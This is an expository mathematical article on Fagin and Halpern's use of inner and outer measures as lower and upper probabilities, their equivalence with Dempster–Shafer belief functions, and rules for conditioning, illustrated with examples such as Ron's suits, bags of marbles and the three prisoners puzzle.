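# Fagin and Halpern's use of inner and outer measures as lower and upper probabilities

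## Modelling an event without a probability and computing its bounds

When an event has no probability of its own, its inner and outer measures give lower and upper bounds on its likelihood. The inner measure is the probability of the largest event inside it that has a probability, and the outer measure is the probability of the smallest event containing it that has one. In *Uncertainty, belief, and probability* (1991), Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed giving an event no probability when you know too little about it, and reasoning with the interval between the two bounds. They also showed that inner measures match, in a precise sense, the belief functions of Dempster–Shafer theory, another way of attaching likelihoods to events.

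The proposal responds to a difficulty with Bayesian reasoning, which represents ignorance badly. A Bayesian agent puts all its uncertainty into one probability function, which in the simplest version gives every event a number. Halpern (2018), in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, gives the example of a coin whose bias nobody knows. If the agent treats heads and tails as equally likely because it has no reason to favour either, and also assumes that the tosses are independent, it ends up more than 99.9% sure that a million tosses will give between 498,000 and 502,000 heads. That is strange confidence for an agent with no idea how the coin is weighted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* quotes a similar doubt from George Boole, who in 1854 thought it "unphilosophical" to insist on a numerical standard for the strength of an expectation.

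Probability theory does not require every event to have a probability. A probability space includes a list of the events that have one, and the list can be short. Li (2025), in *Are nonmeasurable sets significant for epistemology?*, calls an omission from the list a credence gap and notes that many philosophers see no general rule of rationality against such gaps.

Formally, a probability space has three parts. The first is a set S of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. An event is a subset of S. The second part is an algebra, a collection of events that contains S and is closed under complement and union: if A and B are in it, so are "not A" and "A or B". The third is a probability measure μ, which gives each event in the algebra a number from 0 to 1, gives S the number 1, and adds up over disjoint events. Events in the algebra are measurable and all other events are nonmeasurable.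 For any event A, measurable or not,

inner(A) = sup { μ(F) : F is measurable and F ⊆ A }

outer(A) = inf { μ(F) : F is measurable and A ⊆ F }

Here sup is the least upper bound of a set of numbers and inf is the greatest lower bound. In a finite space they are the maximum and the minimum. If A is measurable, both formulas give μ(A). Also, F lies inside "not A" exactly when the complement of F contains A, so outer(A) = 1 − inner(not A).

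Unlike inner and outer measures, lower and upper probabilities are defined from a set of probability measures, each of which gives a number to every event. The lower probability of A is the least value (strictly, the infimum) that any measure in the set gives to A, and the upper probability is the greatest (the supremum). Neither definition refers to an algebra or a missing probability.

### The finite procedure

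In a finite space, the bounds can be computed from the blocks, which are the smallest nonempty measurable events, without searching through all the measurable events. The blocks are disjoint, and every measurable event is a union of them. Two possibilities are in the same block when no measurable event contains one without the other.

1. List the possibilities.
2. Decide which events have known probabilities.
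3. Find the blocks and write down the probability of each.
4. For the inner measure of A, add up the blocks that lie wholly inside A.
5. For the outer measure of A, add up the blocks that share at least one possibility with A.

The gap between the two bounds is therefore the total weight of the blocks that lie partly inside A and partly outside it.

In an example from Fagin and Halpern, Ron owns two blue suits, both single-breasted, and two grey suits, one single-breasted and one double-breasted. Each morning he tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, then takes the rightmost suit of that colour on the rack. His wife arranges the rack, and we know nothing about how she orders the suits. We want to find the probability that Ron wears a single-breasted suit.

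There are four possibilities, one per suit. The coin fixes the probability of blue at 1/2 and of grey at 1/2, but nothing fixes the probability of any particular suit, so the two blue suits form one block and the two grey suits form the other. The event "single-breasted" contains both blue suits and one grey suit. Only the blue block lies inside the event, so the inner measure is 1/2. Both blocks overlap it, so the outer measure is 1. An answer of 3/4 would assume that the arrangement of the rack makes the two grey suits equally likely, and there is no evidence for that.

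The other standard example is a bag of 100 marbles, which Halpern uses and which also opens Halpern and Pucella, in *A Logic for Reasoning about Upper Probabilities*. Thirty marbles are red. The other seventy are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble at random. The possibilities are red, blue and yellow, and the blocks are {red}, with probability 0.3, and {blue, yellow}, with probability 0.7. For "red or yellow", the red block lies inside and the other block straddles the boundary, so the bounds are 0.3 and 1. The remaining events go the same way:

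| Event | Inner measure | Outer measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| red | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| blue | 0 | 0.7 |
| yellow | 0 | 0.7 |
| red or blue | 0.3 | 1 |
| red or yellow | 0.3 | 1 |
| blue or yellow | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Inner measures, unlike probabilities, are not additive. Blue and yellow each have inner measure 0, but "blue or yellow" has 0.7. An event and its complement can also both have low inner measures. Yellow has 0, and its complement, "red or blue", has only 0.3. The remaining 0.7 is the known probability of "blue or yellow", which we cannot divide between the two colours.

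### Why the bounds are lower and upper probabilities

The endpoints of the interval are the tightest possible bounds on the probability of A. An extension of μ fills in the missing probabilities. It is a probability measure ν that gives a number to every subset of S and agrees with μ wherever μ is defined. The inner measure of A is the least value that any extension gives to A, and the outer measure is the greatest.

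Let the blocks be X₁, …, Xₖ with probabilities a₁, …, aₖ. Fagin and Halpern's *A new approach to updating beliefs* (1990) describes the same set-up as a two-stage choice, in which an agent picks block Xᵢ with known probability aᵢ, then picks a possibility within it with some unknown probability. An extension specifies the unknown probabilities in the second stage.

No extension ν of μ can give A a probability below its inner measure, because ν(A) ≥ ν(F) = μ(F) for every measurable F inside A, including the largest. Some extension gives A a probability equal to the inner measure. Any block not wholly inside A has at least one possibility outside A, and the extension can put the block's whole weight there. The only weight left in A is then that of the blocks wholly inside it, which is the inner measure.

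For the upper bound, ν instead assigns all the weight of each block that meets A to a possibility in A. Then ν(A) is the total weight of those blocks, which is the outer measure of A. No extension can exceed this value, because the union of those blocks is a measurable event containing A.

Every value between the bounds is also possible. If ν₀ reaches the lower bound and ν₁ the upper, then for any t from 0 to 1 the mixture (1 − t)ν₀ + tν₁ is also an extension and gives A the value (1 − t)·inner(A) + t·outer(A). In Ron's case, ν₀ assigns the grey suits' entire probability of 1/2 to the double-breasted suit, and ν₁ assigns it to the single-breasted one.

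The inner and outer measures are the lower and upper probabilities for the set of all extensions of μ. For the bag, these extensions are the measures that give red 0.3, blue some number a between 0 and 0.7, and yellow 0.7 − a. (A real bag allows only 71 of them, one for each possible number of yellow marbles, but the extremes are the same.) Different events generally reach their lower bounds under different extensions. The measure that gives yellow 0 gives blue the full 0.7, so you cannot treat the inner measure as a single pessimistic probability measure.

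The statistician I. J. Good had already compared upper and lower probabilities with outer and inner measures in 1962, in "Subjective probability as the measure of a non-measurable set", but only as an analogy, and it has limits. If you know only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, those numbers are valid lower and upper probabilities, but no algebra on heads and tails produces them, because heads is either measurable, with a single probability, or nonmeasurable, with bounds of 0 and 1. Fagin and Halpern's work first appeared as an IBM research report in April 1988. In July of that year, Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo (1988), in *A logic for reasoning about probabilities*, gave a formal logic that covers both measurable and nonmeasurable events. A shorter version of the report followed at the 1989 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and the journal *Computational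 Intelligence* published the full article in 1991. Halpern later wrote a textbook on representations of uncertainty, *Reasoning about uncertainty*, which MIT Press published in 2003 and revised in 2017.

### Infinite spaces

The block procedure can fail when there are infinitely many possibilities. For example, suppose a spinner can stop at any point on a circle, with probability proportional to arc length. If single points are measurable, they are the blocks, and each has probability zero, so adding up their probabilities doesn't give the bounds. You then have to use the sup and inf formulas, and there may be no largest measurable event inside A whose probability equals the sup.

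The choice of algebra also affects the bounds. For example, if the measure is length and the measurable events are finite unions of intervals, the rational numbers between 0 and 1 have inner measure 0 and outer measure 1. If you also allow countable unions of events (a σ-algebra) and require probabilities to add up over countably many disjoint events, the rationals have probability 0, because they are a countable collection of points of length zero.

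The extension result still holds if the measure only has to be finitely additive, meaning that probabilities add up over finitely many disjoint events. Meier (2006), in *Finitely additive beliefs and universal type spaces*, states the two theorems needed. The first, by Łoś and Marczewski, lets you add a single event A to the algebra and assign it any value between its inner and outer measure. The second, by Horn and Tarski, lets you extend the resulting measure to any larger algebra, including the algebra of all subsets.

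With countable additivity, you can still add one event at a time and give it any value between its two bounds, but covering all subsets at once is a problem. Li sets out the classic obstacle, Vitali's proof that, given the axiom of choice, no countably additive probability measure on the circle both covers every subset and gives the same value to any two sets that differ by a rotation. An extension that ignores the symmetry avoids this particular theorem, but it would be an odd choice for modelling a fair spinner.

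Philosophers have recently argued about such sets. Isaacs, Hajek and Hawthorne, in *Non-Measurability, Imprecise Credences, and Imprecise Chances*, hold that some propositions cannot have a precise probability but can have an imprecise one, and that this is much better than none. Dorr (2024), in *Does Non-Measurability Favour Imprecision?*, replies that their premises have implausible consequences when an agent tries to learn from repeated observations whether an outcome goes with a measurable or a nonmeasurable region. Goodsell and Nebel, in *Symmetry, Invariance, and Imprecise Probability*, attack the symmetry principles behind the argument. Li makes the more practical objection that nobody could ever check whether the spinner had landed in such a set. These arguments have little bearing on Ron's suits, where "single-breasted" is nonmeasurable only because we don't know how his wife arranges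 the rack. Anyone can look at what he is wearing, and the extensions that would give the event a probability are easy to write down.

### Getting the model wrong

The bounds are exact relative to the algebra, so an error in the algebra carries over to the bounds. The most common error is to leave out a probability that you know. If you forgot about Ron's coin and kept only the trivial algebra, in which only the empty event and S are measurable, the interval for "single-breasted" would widen from [1/2, 1] to [0, 1]. In Li's example, a lamp blinks exactly when the spinner stops in the first eighth of the circle, but the modeller's algebra contains only quarters of the circle and their unions. The blinking event then has bounds 0 and 1/4, although its probability is 1/8, and the best rule the modeller can state, "it blinks in the first quarter", has a success rate of one half. The modeller could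 have used a finer algebra, since the arc-length probabilities were available.

Some knowledge cannot be represented by a probability measure on any algebra over the original possibilities. Suppose you know that two coins are each fair, but their outcomes may be dependent. An algebra containing the events "the first coin lands heads" and "the second coin lands heads" must also contain "both land heads", whose probability you do not know; it can be anything from 0 to 1/2. If you keep the first coin's event and drop the second's, the bounds on the second coin's chance of heads become [0, 1], so you lose the information that it is fair. In such cases it is better to work directly with the set of probability measures consistent with what you know.

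It is also a mistake to read the interval as a distribution over an unknown probability. The bounds 0 and 0.7 for yellow do not mean that 0.35 is the best guess or that values near the ends are less likely. Two people could each choose a distribution for the bag's contents, one by treating all 71 mixtures as equally likely and the other by assuming that a fair coin decided the colour of each of the seventy marbles. Both get 0.35 for yellow on one draw. For two draws, with the first marble put back, the first person gives two yellows a probability of about 0.165 and the second about 0.124, so at least one of them has added information that was not in the description of the bag. The block procedure gives bounds of 0 and 0.49, since it uses only the fact that both draws avoid red with probability 0.7 × 0.7.

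If you know more, you can often express it by splitting a possibility. Suppose you learn that at least twenty of the seventy marbles are blue. No algebra on the three possibilities red, blue and yellow can express "at least", but you can treat drawing one of twenty certainly blue marbles as a separate possibility. The blocks are then red with probability 0.3, the certain blues with 0.2, and the remaining fifty marbles, blue or yellow, with 0.5. Blue now has a probability between 0.2 and 0.7, and yellow between 0 and 0.5.

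## Converting between inner measures and belief functions

Belief functions are the lower bounds that Dempster–Shafer theory puts on events. Every inner measure is a belief function, but to turn a belief function into an inner measure, you usually have to split some possibilities first, as we did with the blue marbles.

### Belief, plausibility and mass

A mass function m puts nonnegative weights on nonempty sets of possibilities, and the weights add up to one. Fagin and Halpern describe m(A) as the weight of evidence for A over and above the evidence for any smaller set inside A. The belief in A and the plausibility of A are

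Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B ⊆ A

Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B that overlap A

For example, a mass of 0.7 on {blue, yellow} adds 0.7 to the belief in "blue or yellow" and to the plausibility of blue, but nothing to the belief in blue. If all the mass is on single possibilities, belief and plausibility are equal and form an ordinary probability measure. If all the mass is on S, every event except the empty set and S has belief 0 and plausibility 1.

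Arthur Dempster's construction from the 1960s, which *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) uses as its definition, starts with an ordinary probability space and a multivalued mapping that sends each outcome ω in that space to a nonempty set Γ(ω) of possibilities in S. The belief in A is the probability that Γ(ω) lies inside A, and m(B) is the probability that Γ(ω) is exactly B.

Glenn Shafer, who developed Dempster's idea into a theory of evidence in 1976, also gave a definition without masses. A belief function gives the empty set 0 and S 1, and for any events A₁, …, Aₙ it satisfies

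Bel(A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ) ≥ Σ (−1)^(|I|+1) Bel(⋂ᵢ∈I Aᵢ)

where the sum runs over all nonempty subsets I of {1, …, n}. As Halpern explains, this is the inclusion–exclusion rule for probabilities with "=" weakened to "≥". For two events it comes to

Bel(A ∪ B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A ∩ B)

A probability measure always gives equality here, because subtracting the probability of the overlap corrects for counting it twice. With a belief function, the left side can be larger, because a set with positive mass can lie inside A ∪ B without lying inside A or inside B. In the bag with thirty red marbles, {blue, yellow} is such a set when A = {blue} and B = {yellow}, and the left side is 0.7 while the right side is 0.

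The argument for n events is by counting. Suppose a set with positive mass lies inside exactly j of the events, with j at least 1. On the right, its mass is added j times for the single events, subtracted (j choose 2) times for the pairwise intersections, and so on, for a net count of exactly 1. It also counts once on the left. Sets that lie inside the union but inside none of the events count only on the left.

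Shafer also proved that on a finite space each belief function comes from exactly one mass function. You can recover it with

m(A) = Σ (−1)^(|A∖B|) Bel(B), summed over all B ⊆ A

For two possibilities x and y, m({x, y}) = Bel({x, y}) − Bel({x}) − Bel({y}), which is how much the belief in the pair exceeds the sum of the beliefs in x and y separately.

### From blocks to masses

We can turn an inner measure into a belief function by giving each block a mass equal to its probability. Bel(A) is then the total mass of the blocks inside A, which is the inner measure of A, and Pl(A) is the total mass of the blocks that overlap A, which is the outer measure. For Ron's suits, the blue pair and the grey pair each get mass 1/2. The result also holds on infinite spaces, where there may be no useful blocks. According to *How to assess coherent beliefs* (2021), the inner measure of any finitely additive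 probability is a belief function.

A belief function on a finite set S is an inner measure on S exactly when no two sets with positive mass overlap. An inner measure on S has only one mass function, which gives positive weight only to blocks, and blocks never overlap. Conversely, if the sets with positive mass are disjoint, you can use them as blocks and put any leftover possibilities in one more block with probability zero.

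### From masses to blocks

Fagin and Halpern's result must cover even simple cases such as Bel(p) = 1/2 and Bel(not p) = 0. With one possibility for p and one for "not p", the masses are 1/2 on {p} and 1/2 on {p, not p}. Because these sets overlap, no measure on an algebra over the two possibilities has Bel as its inner measure.

The solution is to give p one copy for each set that contains it:

1. Find the mass function.
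2. For each set A with positive mass and each member w of A, make a copy (A, w).
3. Treat all the copies made from the same A as one block, with probability m(A).
4. Replace each old event B by B′, the collection of all copies (A, w) with w in B.

The block made from A lies inside B′ exactly when A ⊆ B. The inner measure of B′ is therefore the sum of m(A) over all A ⊆ B, which is Bel(B). Frittella, Manoorkar and colleagues (2019) prove this in full in *Toward a Dempster-Shafer theory of concepts*. They make copies for every subset of S, including those with mass zero, so a possibility that the evidence rules out still has a copy. The four steps above drop such possibilities, but the bounds are the same either way.

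In the case of p, there are three copies: p from the set {p}, p from the set {p, not p}, and "not p" from the set {p, not p}. The first copy forms one block with probability 1/2, and the other two form a second block with probability 1/2. The event p consists of the two copies of p. It contains only the first block, so its inner measure is 1/2. The event "not p" contains no block, so its inner measure is 0.

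An example in Bjorndahl's *A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation* (2025) gives the copies of p a natural meaning. A friend looks at a fair coin and tells you "heads". Beforehand, you thought there was a 60% chance that your friend would report accurately, a 20% chance that they would say "heads" regardless of the coin, and a 20% chance that they would say "tails" regardless. Three cases remain: the friend is accurate and the coin landed heads (probability 3/5), the friend always says "heads" and the coin landed heads (1/5), or the friend always says "heads" and the coin landed tails (1/5). Bjorndahl defines belief in heads as the probability that the report, correctly interpreted, guarantees heads, so it is 3/5. For the coin alone, the masses are 3/5 on {heads} and 2/5 on {heads, tails}, the same overlapping pattern as before. The three remaining cases are the three copies, and each kind of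 friend is a block.

The ordinary conditional probability of heads is 4/5, because you know the coin is fair. This is 1/5 more than the lower bound of 3/5, and the difference is the probability that the coin landed heads but the report was no evidence of it. The interval from 3/5 to 1 isn't the tightest bound you could give, because the masses leave out the fact that the coin is fair.

Halpern's variant of the bag of marbles needs two copies of red. All you know now is that at most 50 of the 100 marbles are blue and at most 50 are yellow. The bounds on one draw are:

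| Event | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| red | 0 | 1 |
| blue | 0 | 1/2 |
| yellow | 0 | 1/2 |
| red or blue | 1/2 | 1 |
| red or yellow | 1/2 | 1 |
| blue or yellow | 0 | 1 |

The formula for recovering masses gives 1/2 on {red, blue}, 1/2 on {red, yellow} and 0 on every other set. Both sets contain red, so no algebra on the three colours produces these bounds. Red is therefore split into two copies, giving the blocks {red₁, blue} and {red₂, yellow}, each with probability 1/2. "Red or blue" becomes {red₁, red₂, blue}, which contains all of the first block and part of the second, so its bounds are 1/2 and 1. Red becomes {red₁, red₂}, which contains only part of each block, so its bounds are 0 and 1.

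The copies again have a physical meaning. For any numbers of blue and yellow marbles within the limits, you could sort the bag into two piles of fifty, one with all the blue marbles and the other with all the yellow, and with red marbles making up the rest of each. Red₁ is a red marble from the blue pile, and red₂ is one from the yellow pile.

This also works for the coin whose chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, which no algebra on heads and tails could represent. Its masses are 0.4 on heads, 0.4 on tails and 0.2 on {heads, tails}, so four copies are enough.

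The construction also shows why every belief function is a lower probability. An extension of the measure on the copies divides each mass m(A) among the members of A, in any proportions. The inner measure of a set is the least value any extension gives it, so Bel(B) is the least probability B can get from dividing up the masses.

### Formulas or sets

Fagin and Halpern stated the equivalence for formulas. Take finitely many basic propositions, such as p and q, and build formulas from them with "not", "and" and "or". A model has a set of states and specifies which basic propositions are true in each state. It also has either a probability measure on some algebra of states or a belief function on all sets of states. The value of a formula is the inner measure of, or the belief in, the set of states where it is true. The theorem has two halves:

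- For every model with a probability measure, there is a model with a belief function that gives every formula the same value.
- For every model with a belief function, there is a model with a probability measure that gives every formula the same value.

The two models need not have the same states. Different states can make exactly the same basic propositions true. The copies red₁ and red₂ do this, so no formula distinguishes between them.

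Voorbraak (1992), in *Belief functions and inner measures*, objected to the claim that inner measures and belief functions are essentially the same. On the subsets of a fixed set S, the inner measures are a proper subclass of the belief functions. To get all the belief functions on S from inner measures, you generally need a refinement, which is a finer space where one possibility in S can correspond to several. In Voorbraak's view, the way Fagin and Halpern assign values to formulas hides this.

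Voorbraak is right that the inner measures on a fixed space are a proper subclass of the belief functions, and the subclass is much smaller. On two possibilities, a belief function is a pair of numbers x = Bel(p) and y = Bel(not p) with x + y at most 1. These pairs fill a triangle, and the inner measures are just the edge where x + y = 1 (p is measurable) and the corner where both are 0 (p is nonmeasurable). On n possibilities, a belief function has 2ⁿ − 2 free numbers and an inner measure has at most n − 1, so for three colours the counts are six and at most two.

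The theorem still holds, because it allows the state space to change. But a belief function on your own list of possibilities may not come from any algebra on that list. Dempster–Shafer theory also uses refinements. *Visions of a Generalized Probability Theory* (Cuzzolin, 2018) describes how Shafer used families of compatible spaces to represent the same question at different levels of detail. Dempster's mapping also gives a general interpretation of the copies, in which (A, w) is the case where the evidence points to the set A and the truth is w.

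The finer space can be large, though. If every nonempty subset of n possibilities has positive mass, it contains n·2ⁿ⁻¹ copies, which is 12 for three possibilities and 5,120 for ten. It's easier to calculate with the masses directly.

### Bounds that are not belief functions

Some lower probabilities are not belief functions, and refining the space doesn't change that. Halpern gives an example with four possibilities, a, b, c and d, and two candidate measures. The first measure gives each possibility 1/4, and the second gives a and c 1/2 each. The lower probabilities of {a, b} and {b, c} are both 1/2, since the measures agree on these sets. The lower probability of {b} is 0, under the second measure, and that of {a, b, c} is 3/4, under the first. A belief function would have to give {a, b, c} at least 1/2 + 1/2 − 0 = 1. Calculating masses from these lower probabilities gives {a, b, c} a mass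 of −1/4.

Lower probabilities can fail the same test even when the information is quite ordinary, as with the previous section's two fair coins, which may depend on each other in any way. "The first coin lands heads" and "the second coin lands heads" each have lower probability 1/2, and "both land heads" has lower probability 0. A belief function would therefore have to give "at least one lands heads" the value 1, but its lower probability is 1/2, because the coins might always match.

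Lower probabilities obey a weaker rule, due to Anger and Lembcke (1985), based on how many times a list of events covers each possibility. In the die example, the sets {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c} each have lower probability 1/2, and together they cover each member of {a, b, c} exactly twice. Under any single measure, their probabilities therefore add up to twice the probability of {a, b, c}. Twice the lower probability of {a, b, c} must then be at least 3/2, so the smallest value it could have is 3/4.

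Even when the bounds form a belief function, they may leave out part of what you know. Suppose you learn only that the bag has exactly as many blue marbles as yellow ones. The probability of blue can be anything from 0 to 1/2, yellow has the same probability, and red has the rest. The bounds for all the events are the same as in the 50-marble table, so the masses are the same too. Yet a bag with 50 blue marbles, 50 red and no yellow fits the 50-marble description, even though it doesn't have as many blue marbles as yellow ones.

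So you can't recover the equality from the belief function. Halpern converts a belief function to a set of measures by taking every measure that gives each event a probability at least as large as its belief, which here produces the larger, 50-marble set. If a relation between probabilities matters to you, it's better to keep the set of measures.

### Axioms for reasoning about belief

The version for formulas is exactly what you need for a logic of belief, since a logic deals in formulas. In *Logic for reasoning about probabilities*, Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo allow statements such as "the probability of E₁ is at least twice the probability of E₂". In symbols, these are combinations of inequalities

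a₁w(φ₁) + … + aₖw(φₖ) ≥ c

where the φs are formulas and w(φ) is the probability of φ, or its inner measure if φ may be nonmeasurable.

The axioms cover propositional reasoning, linear inequalities and w itself. Values of w are never negative, tautologies have value 1, and logically equivalent formulas have equal values. If every formula is measurable, there is also an additivity axiom: w(φ and ψ) + w(φ and not ψ) = w(φ). In the general case, w(false) = 0 and the inclusion–exclusion inequality replace additivity. The resulting system is sound and complete, meaning it proves exactly the statements that hold in every model. By the equivalence theorem, the same axioms are sound and complete for belief functions.

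For example, suppose w(p) ≥ 0.7 and w(q) ≥ 0.6. The inequality gives w(p or q) ≥ 0.7 + 0.6 − w(p and q), and w(p or q) is at most 1, so w(p and q) ≥ 0.3. The inequality also allows a separate assignment with w(p) = 1/2 and w(not p) = 0, which additivity would rule out.

Deciding whether some model satisfies a given statement is NP-complete, with or without measurability, just as it is for plain propositional logic. This is surprisingly good, given that five basic propositions already produce 32 combinations of truth values and more than four billion sets of combinations, each with its own belief. Halpern and Pucella later extended this result to upper probabilities in general. They replaced additivity with a version of Anger and Lembcke's covering rule, and satisfiability remained NP-complete.

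Guallart (2024), in *Modal Semantics for Reasoning with Probability and Uncertainty*, attaches belief functions to sets of states, because the belief operator reduces to ordinary probability if a model gives every state a probability. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár (2025), in *Complexity of Łukasiewicz Modal Probabilistic Logics*, keep every event measurable and get their bounds from an agent's uncertainty about which state it is in. In their example, a robot fetches the right item from a warehouse with probability 0.8 if the light is on and 0.2 if it is off. For someone who can't tell whether the light is on, the lower and upper probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. Deciding whether a conclusion follows from given premises in their logic is PSPACE-complete, and most computer scientists expect PSPACE-complete problems to be harder than NP-complete ones. *Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge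 in Fuzzy Modal Logic* (2026) shows that satisfiability in a related logic is also PSPACE-complete.

Belief functions also appear in other logics. *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2024) combines them with a logic in which a statement can be true, false, both or neither, so that contradictory evidence doesn't make everything provable. Validity in the combined logic is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete satisfiability. *Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2025) builds belief and plausibility functions on finite spaces into a programming language. In *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities* (2025), belief functions arise as the probabilities of certain "if … then" statements.

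## Updating the bounds on new evidence

When you learn that an event B has happened, you need new bounds on the probability of every other event. With a single probability measure, the new probability of A is Pr(A ∩ B) / Pr(B). This formula has two well-known extensions to belief functions, and so to inner measures, and they can give quite different answers.

### Two rules for conditioning

Fagin and Halpern start from all the probability measures that are compatible with the belief function, meaning that they give every event at least as much probability as its belief. You condition each of these measures on B, and the lowest and highest results for A are the new bounds:

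Bel(A|B) = Bel(A ∩ B) / (Bel(A ∩ B) + Pl(not A ∩ B))

Pl(A|B) = Pl(A ∩ B) / (Pl(A ∩ B) + Bel(not A ∩ B))

The first formula comes from writing the probability of A given B as x / (x + y), where x is the probability of "A and B" and y is the probability of "not A and B". This ratio is lowest when x takes its smallest possible value, Bel(A ∩ B), and y takes its largest, Pl(not A ∩ B). A single measure can reach both values by putting each set's mass on "not A and B" if the set overlaps it, and otherwise outside B if the set has points there.

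The formulas require Bel(B) to be positive, since otherwise some compatible measure gives B probability zero and you can't condition that measure on B. Halpern later preferred to drop such measures and condition the rest on B.

Fagin and Halpern credit Walley (1981), Smets and Kennes (1989), and de Campos, Lamata and Moral (1990) with finding these formulas earlier, and they also found the expression in Dempster's 1967 paper, "lost in a welter of notation". They added a proof that the result is always a belief function. This isn't obvious, because the lower bounds over a set of measures are often not belief functions, and de Campos, Lamata and Moral had left the question open.

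Dempster's own rule for conditioning moves masses instead. When you learn B, the mass on a set C moves to the part of C that lies inside B. If C has no such part, you discard its mass, and you scale up the remaining masses so that they add up to one. With a double bar to mark this rule, the plausibility of A becomes

Pl(A||B) = Pl(A ∩ B) / Pl(B)

and the belief in A is one minus the new plausibility of "not A".

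Suppose you draw a marble from the bag with thirty red marbles and seventy that are blue or yellow, and you learn that it is not blue. If you condition every compatible measure on this, the lower bound for red is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7) = 0.3, which is correct if all seventy of the other marbles are yellow. The upper bound is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0) = 1, which is correct if none are. Dempster's rule moves the 0.7 on {blue, yellow} to yellow, so red has a probability of exactly 0.3. That is correct only if the bag has no blue marbles, which you don't know.

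Dempster's rule and conditioning every measure give the same bounds whenever B is measurable. For example, if you had learned only that the marble wasn't red, both would give blue the bounds 0 and 1. Dempster's interval always lies within the interval from conditioning every measure.

### The three prisoners

Fagin and Halpern's main test case is an old puzzle, which the statistician Persi Diaconis raised in a 1978 review of Shafer's book. A fair lottery has picked one of three prisoners, a, b and c, to live, and the other two will die. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one prisoner other than a who will die. The truthful jailer says "b". Prisoner a reasons that only he and c are left, so his chance of living has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. But he would have reasoned the same way if the jailer had said "c", and he knew beforehand that he would hear one name or the other.

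Part of the trouble is that prisoner a's list of possibilities leaves out what the jailer says. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer draws the lesson that, strictly, you can condition on new information only if your model includes a protocol, a set of rules for what you might be told and when.

Including the jailer's answer gives four outcomes, (a, b), (a, c), (b, c) and (c, b), where the first letter is the survivor and the second is the name the jailer gives. The lottery gives each prisoner a 1/3 chance of living, so the blocks are {(a, b), (a, c)}, {(b, c)} and {(c, b)}, each with probability 1/3. The story does not specify how the jailer chooses between b and c when a survives. The event "the jailer says b" is {(a, b), (c, b)}, which contains only one of the two outcomes in the first block and is therefore nonmeasurable.

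| Event | Inner measure | Outer measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the jailer says b | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| a lives and the jailer says b | 0 | 1/3 |
| a dies and the jailer says b | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Conditioning every measure gives a's chance of living a lower bound of 0 / (0 + 1/3) = 0 and an upper bound of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2. Under Dempster's rule, the plausibility that he lives is (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2, and the plausibility that he dies is also 1/2, so the interval shrinks to the point 1/2.

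The interval from 0 to 1/2 has a simple explanation. Let α be the probability that the jailer says "b" when a is the survivor. Then a's chance of living, given that the jailer says "b", is

(α/3) / (α/3 + 1/3) = α / (α + 1)

If the jailer tosses a fair coin, α is 1/2 and a's chance of survival is still 1/3. If the jailer avoids saying "b" whenever he can, α is 0 and a is sure to die. If he says "b" whenever he can, α is 1 and a's chance is 1/2.

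Dempster's answer is therefore right if the jailer says "b" whenever he can. Fagin and Halpern show a more general result for a model in which a block is chosen first, and then a possibility within it. Dempster's conditioning gives the correct bounds if the second choice is a possibility in B whenever the block contains one.

That is a strange thing to assume about the jailer. If he had said "c", Dempster's rule would again have given 1/2, but on the assumption that he says "c" whenever he can, which is even stranger because no jailer can have both habits.

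### The sure-thing principle and the order of evidence

The prisoners example also shows that Dempster's conditioning violates the sure-thing principle, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. Under this principle, if your belief in p would be at least some number whether you learned q or "not q", it should be at least that number now. Under Dempster's rule, prisoner a's belief that he will live starts at 1/3 but becomes 1/2 whichever name he hears.

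Conditioning every measure can't raise the lower bound on p in both cases. If both conditional lower bounds are at least some number, every compatible measure gives p at least that probability in both cases. Each measure's overall probability for p is an average of its two conditional probabilities, so it is also at least that number, and so is the lower bound.

The result of successive updates can depend on their order if you keep only the bounds. Fagin and Halpern attribute this to information that the bounds leave out. Suppose a marble is drawn from a bag of 25 red marbles, 25 green ones, and 50 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. You first learn that the marble isn't blue. Depending on how many yellow marbles there are, the probability of red is now somewhere from 1/4 to 1/2, and so is the probability of green. You then learn that the marble is red or green. Applying the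 formula to these bounds gives red a lower bound of (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3 and an upper bound of 2/3.

Now suppose the messages come in the other order. When you learn that the marble is red or green, the probability of red is exactly 1/2, because the bag has 25 of each. Learning next that it isn't blue adds nothing, so the probability stays at 1/2. In the first order, the bounds no longer reflected that red and green are equally likely.

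Under Dempster's conditioning, both orders give 1/2, and conditioning on one event and then the other always gives the same result as conditioning on both at once. You can also make the order irrelevant without switching rules if you keep the whole set of measures and calculate the bounds only at the end, because the order doesn't matter for any single measure.

Halpern gives another reason to keep the set of probability measures. The bag with at most 50 blue and at most 50 yellow marbles and the bag with equal numbers of the two start with the same bounds. If you then learn that the marble isn't red, the probability of blue can be anything from 0 to 1 for the first bag, but is exactly 1/2 for the second.

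### Dilation

Keeping the set of measures doesn't solve every problem, because new evidence can still widen the bounds. Before prisoner a hears the jailer, his chance of living is exactly 1/3. Afterwards, the bounds on that chance are 0 and 1/2, whichever name he hears. This widening is called dilation, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman showed in 1993 that it is quite general.

Roger White gave a starker case in 2010, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. You have no idea whether some proposition X is true. Someone who knows writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side, hiding which side is heads. The coin lands with "X" facing up. It has landed heads exactly if X is true, so your probability for heads widens from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if "not X" had come up.

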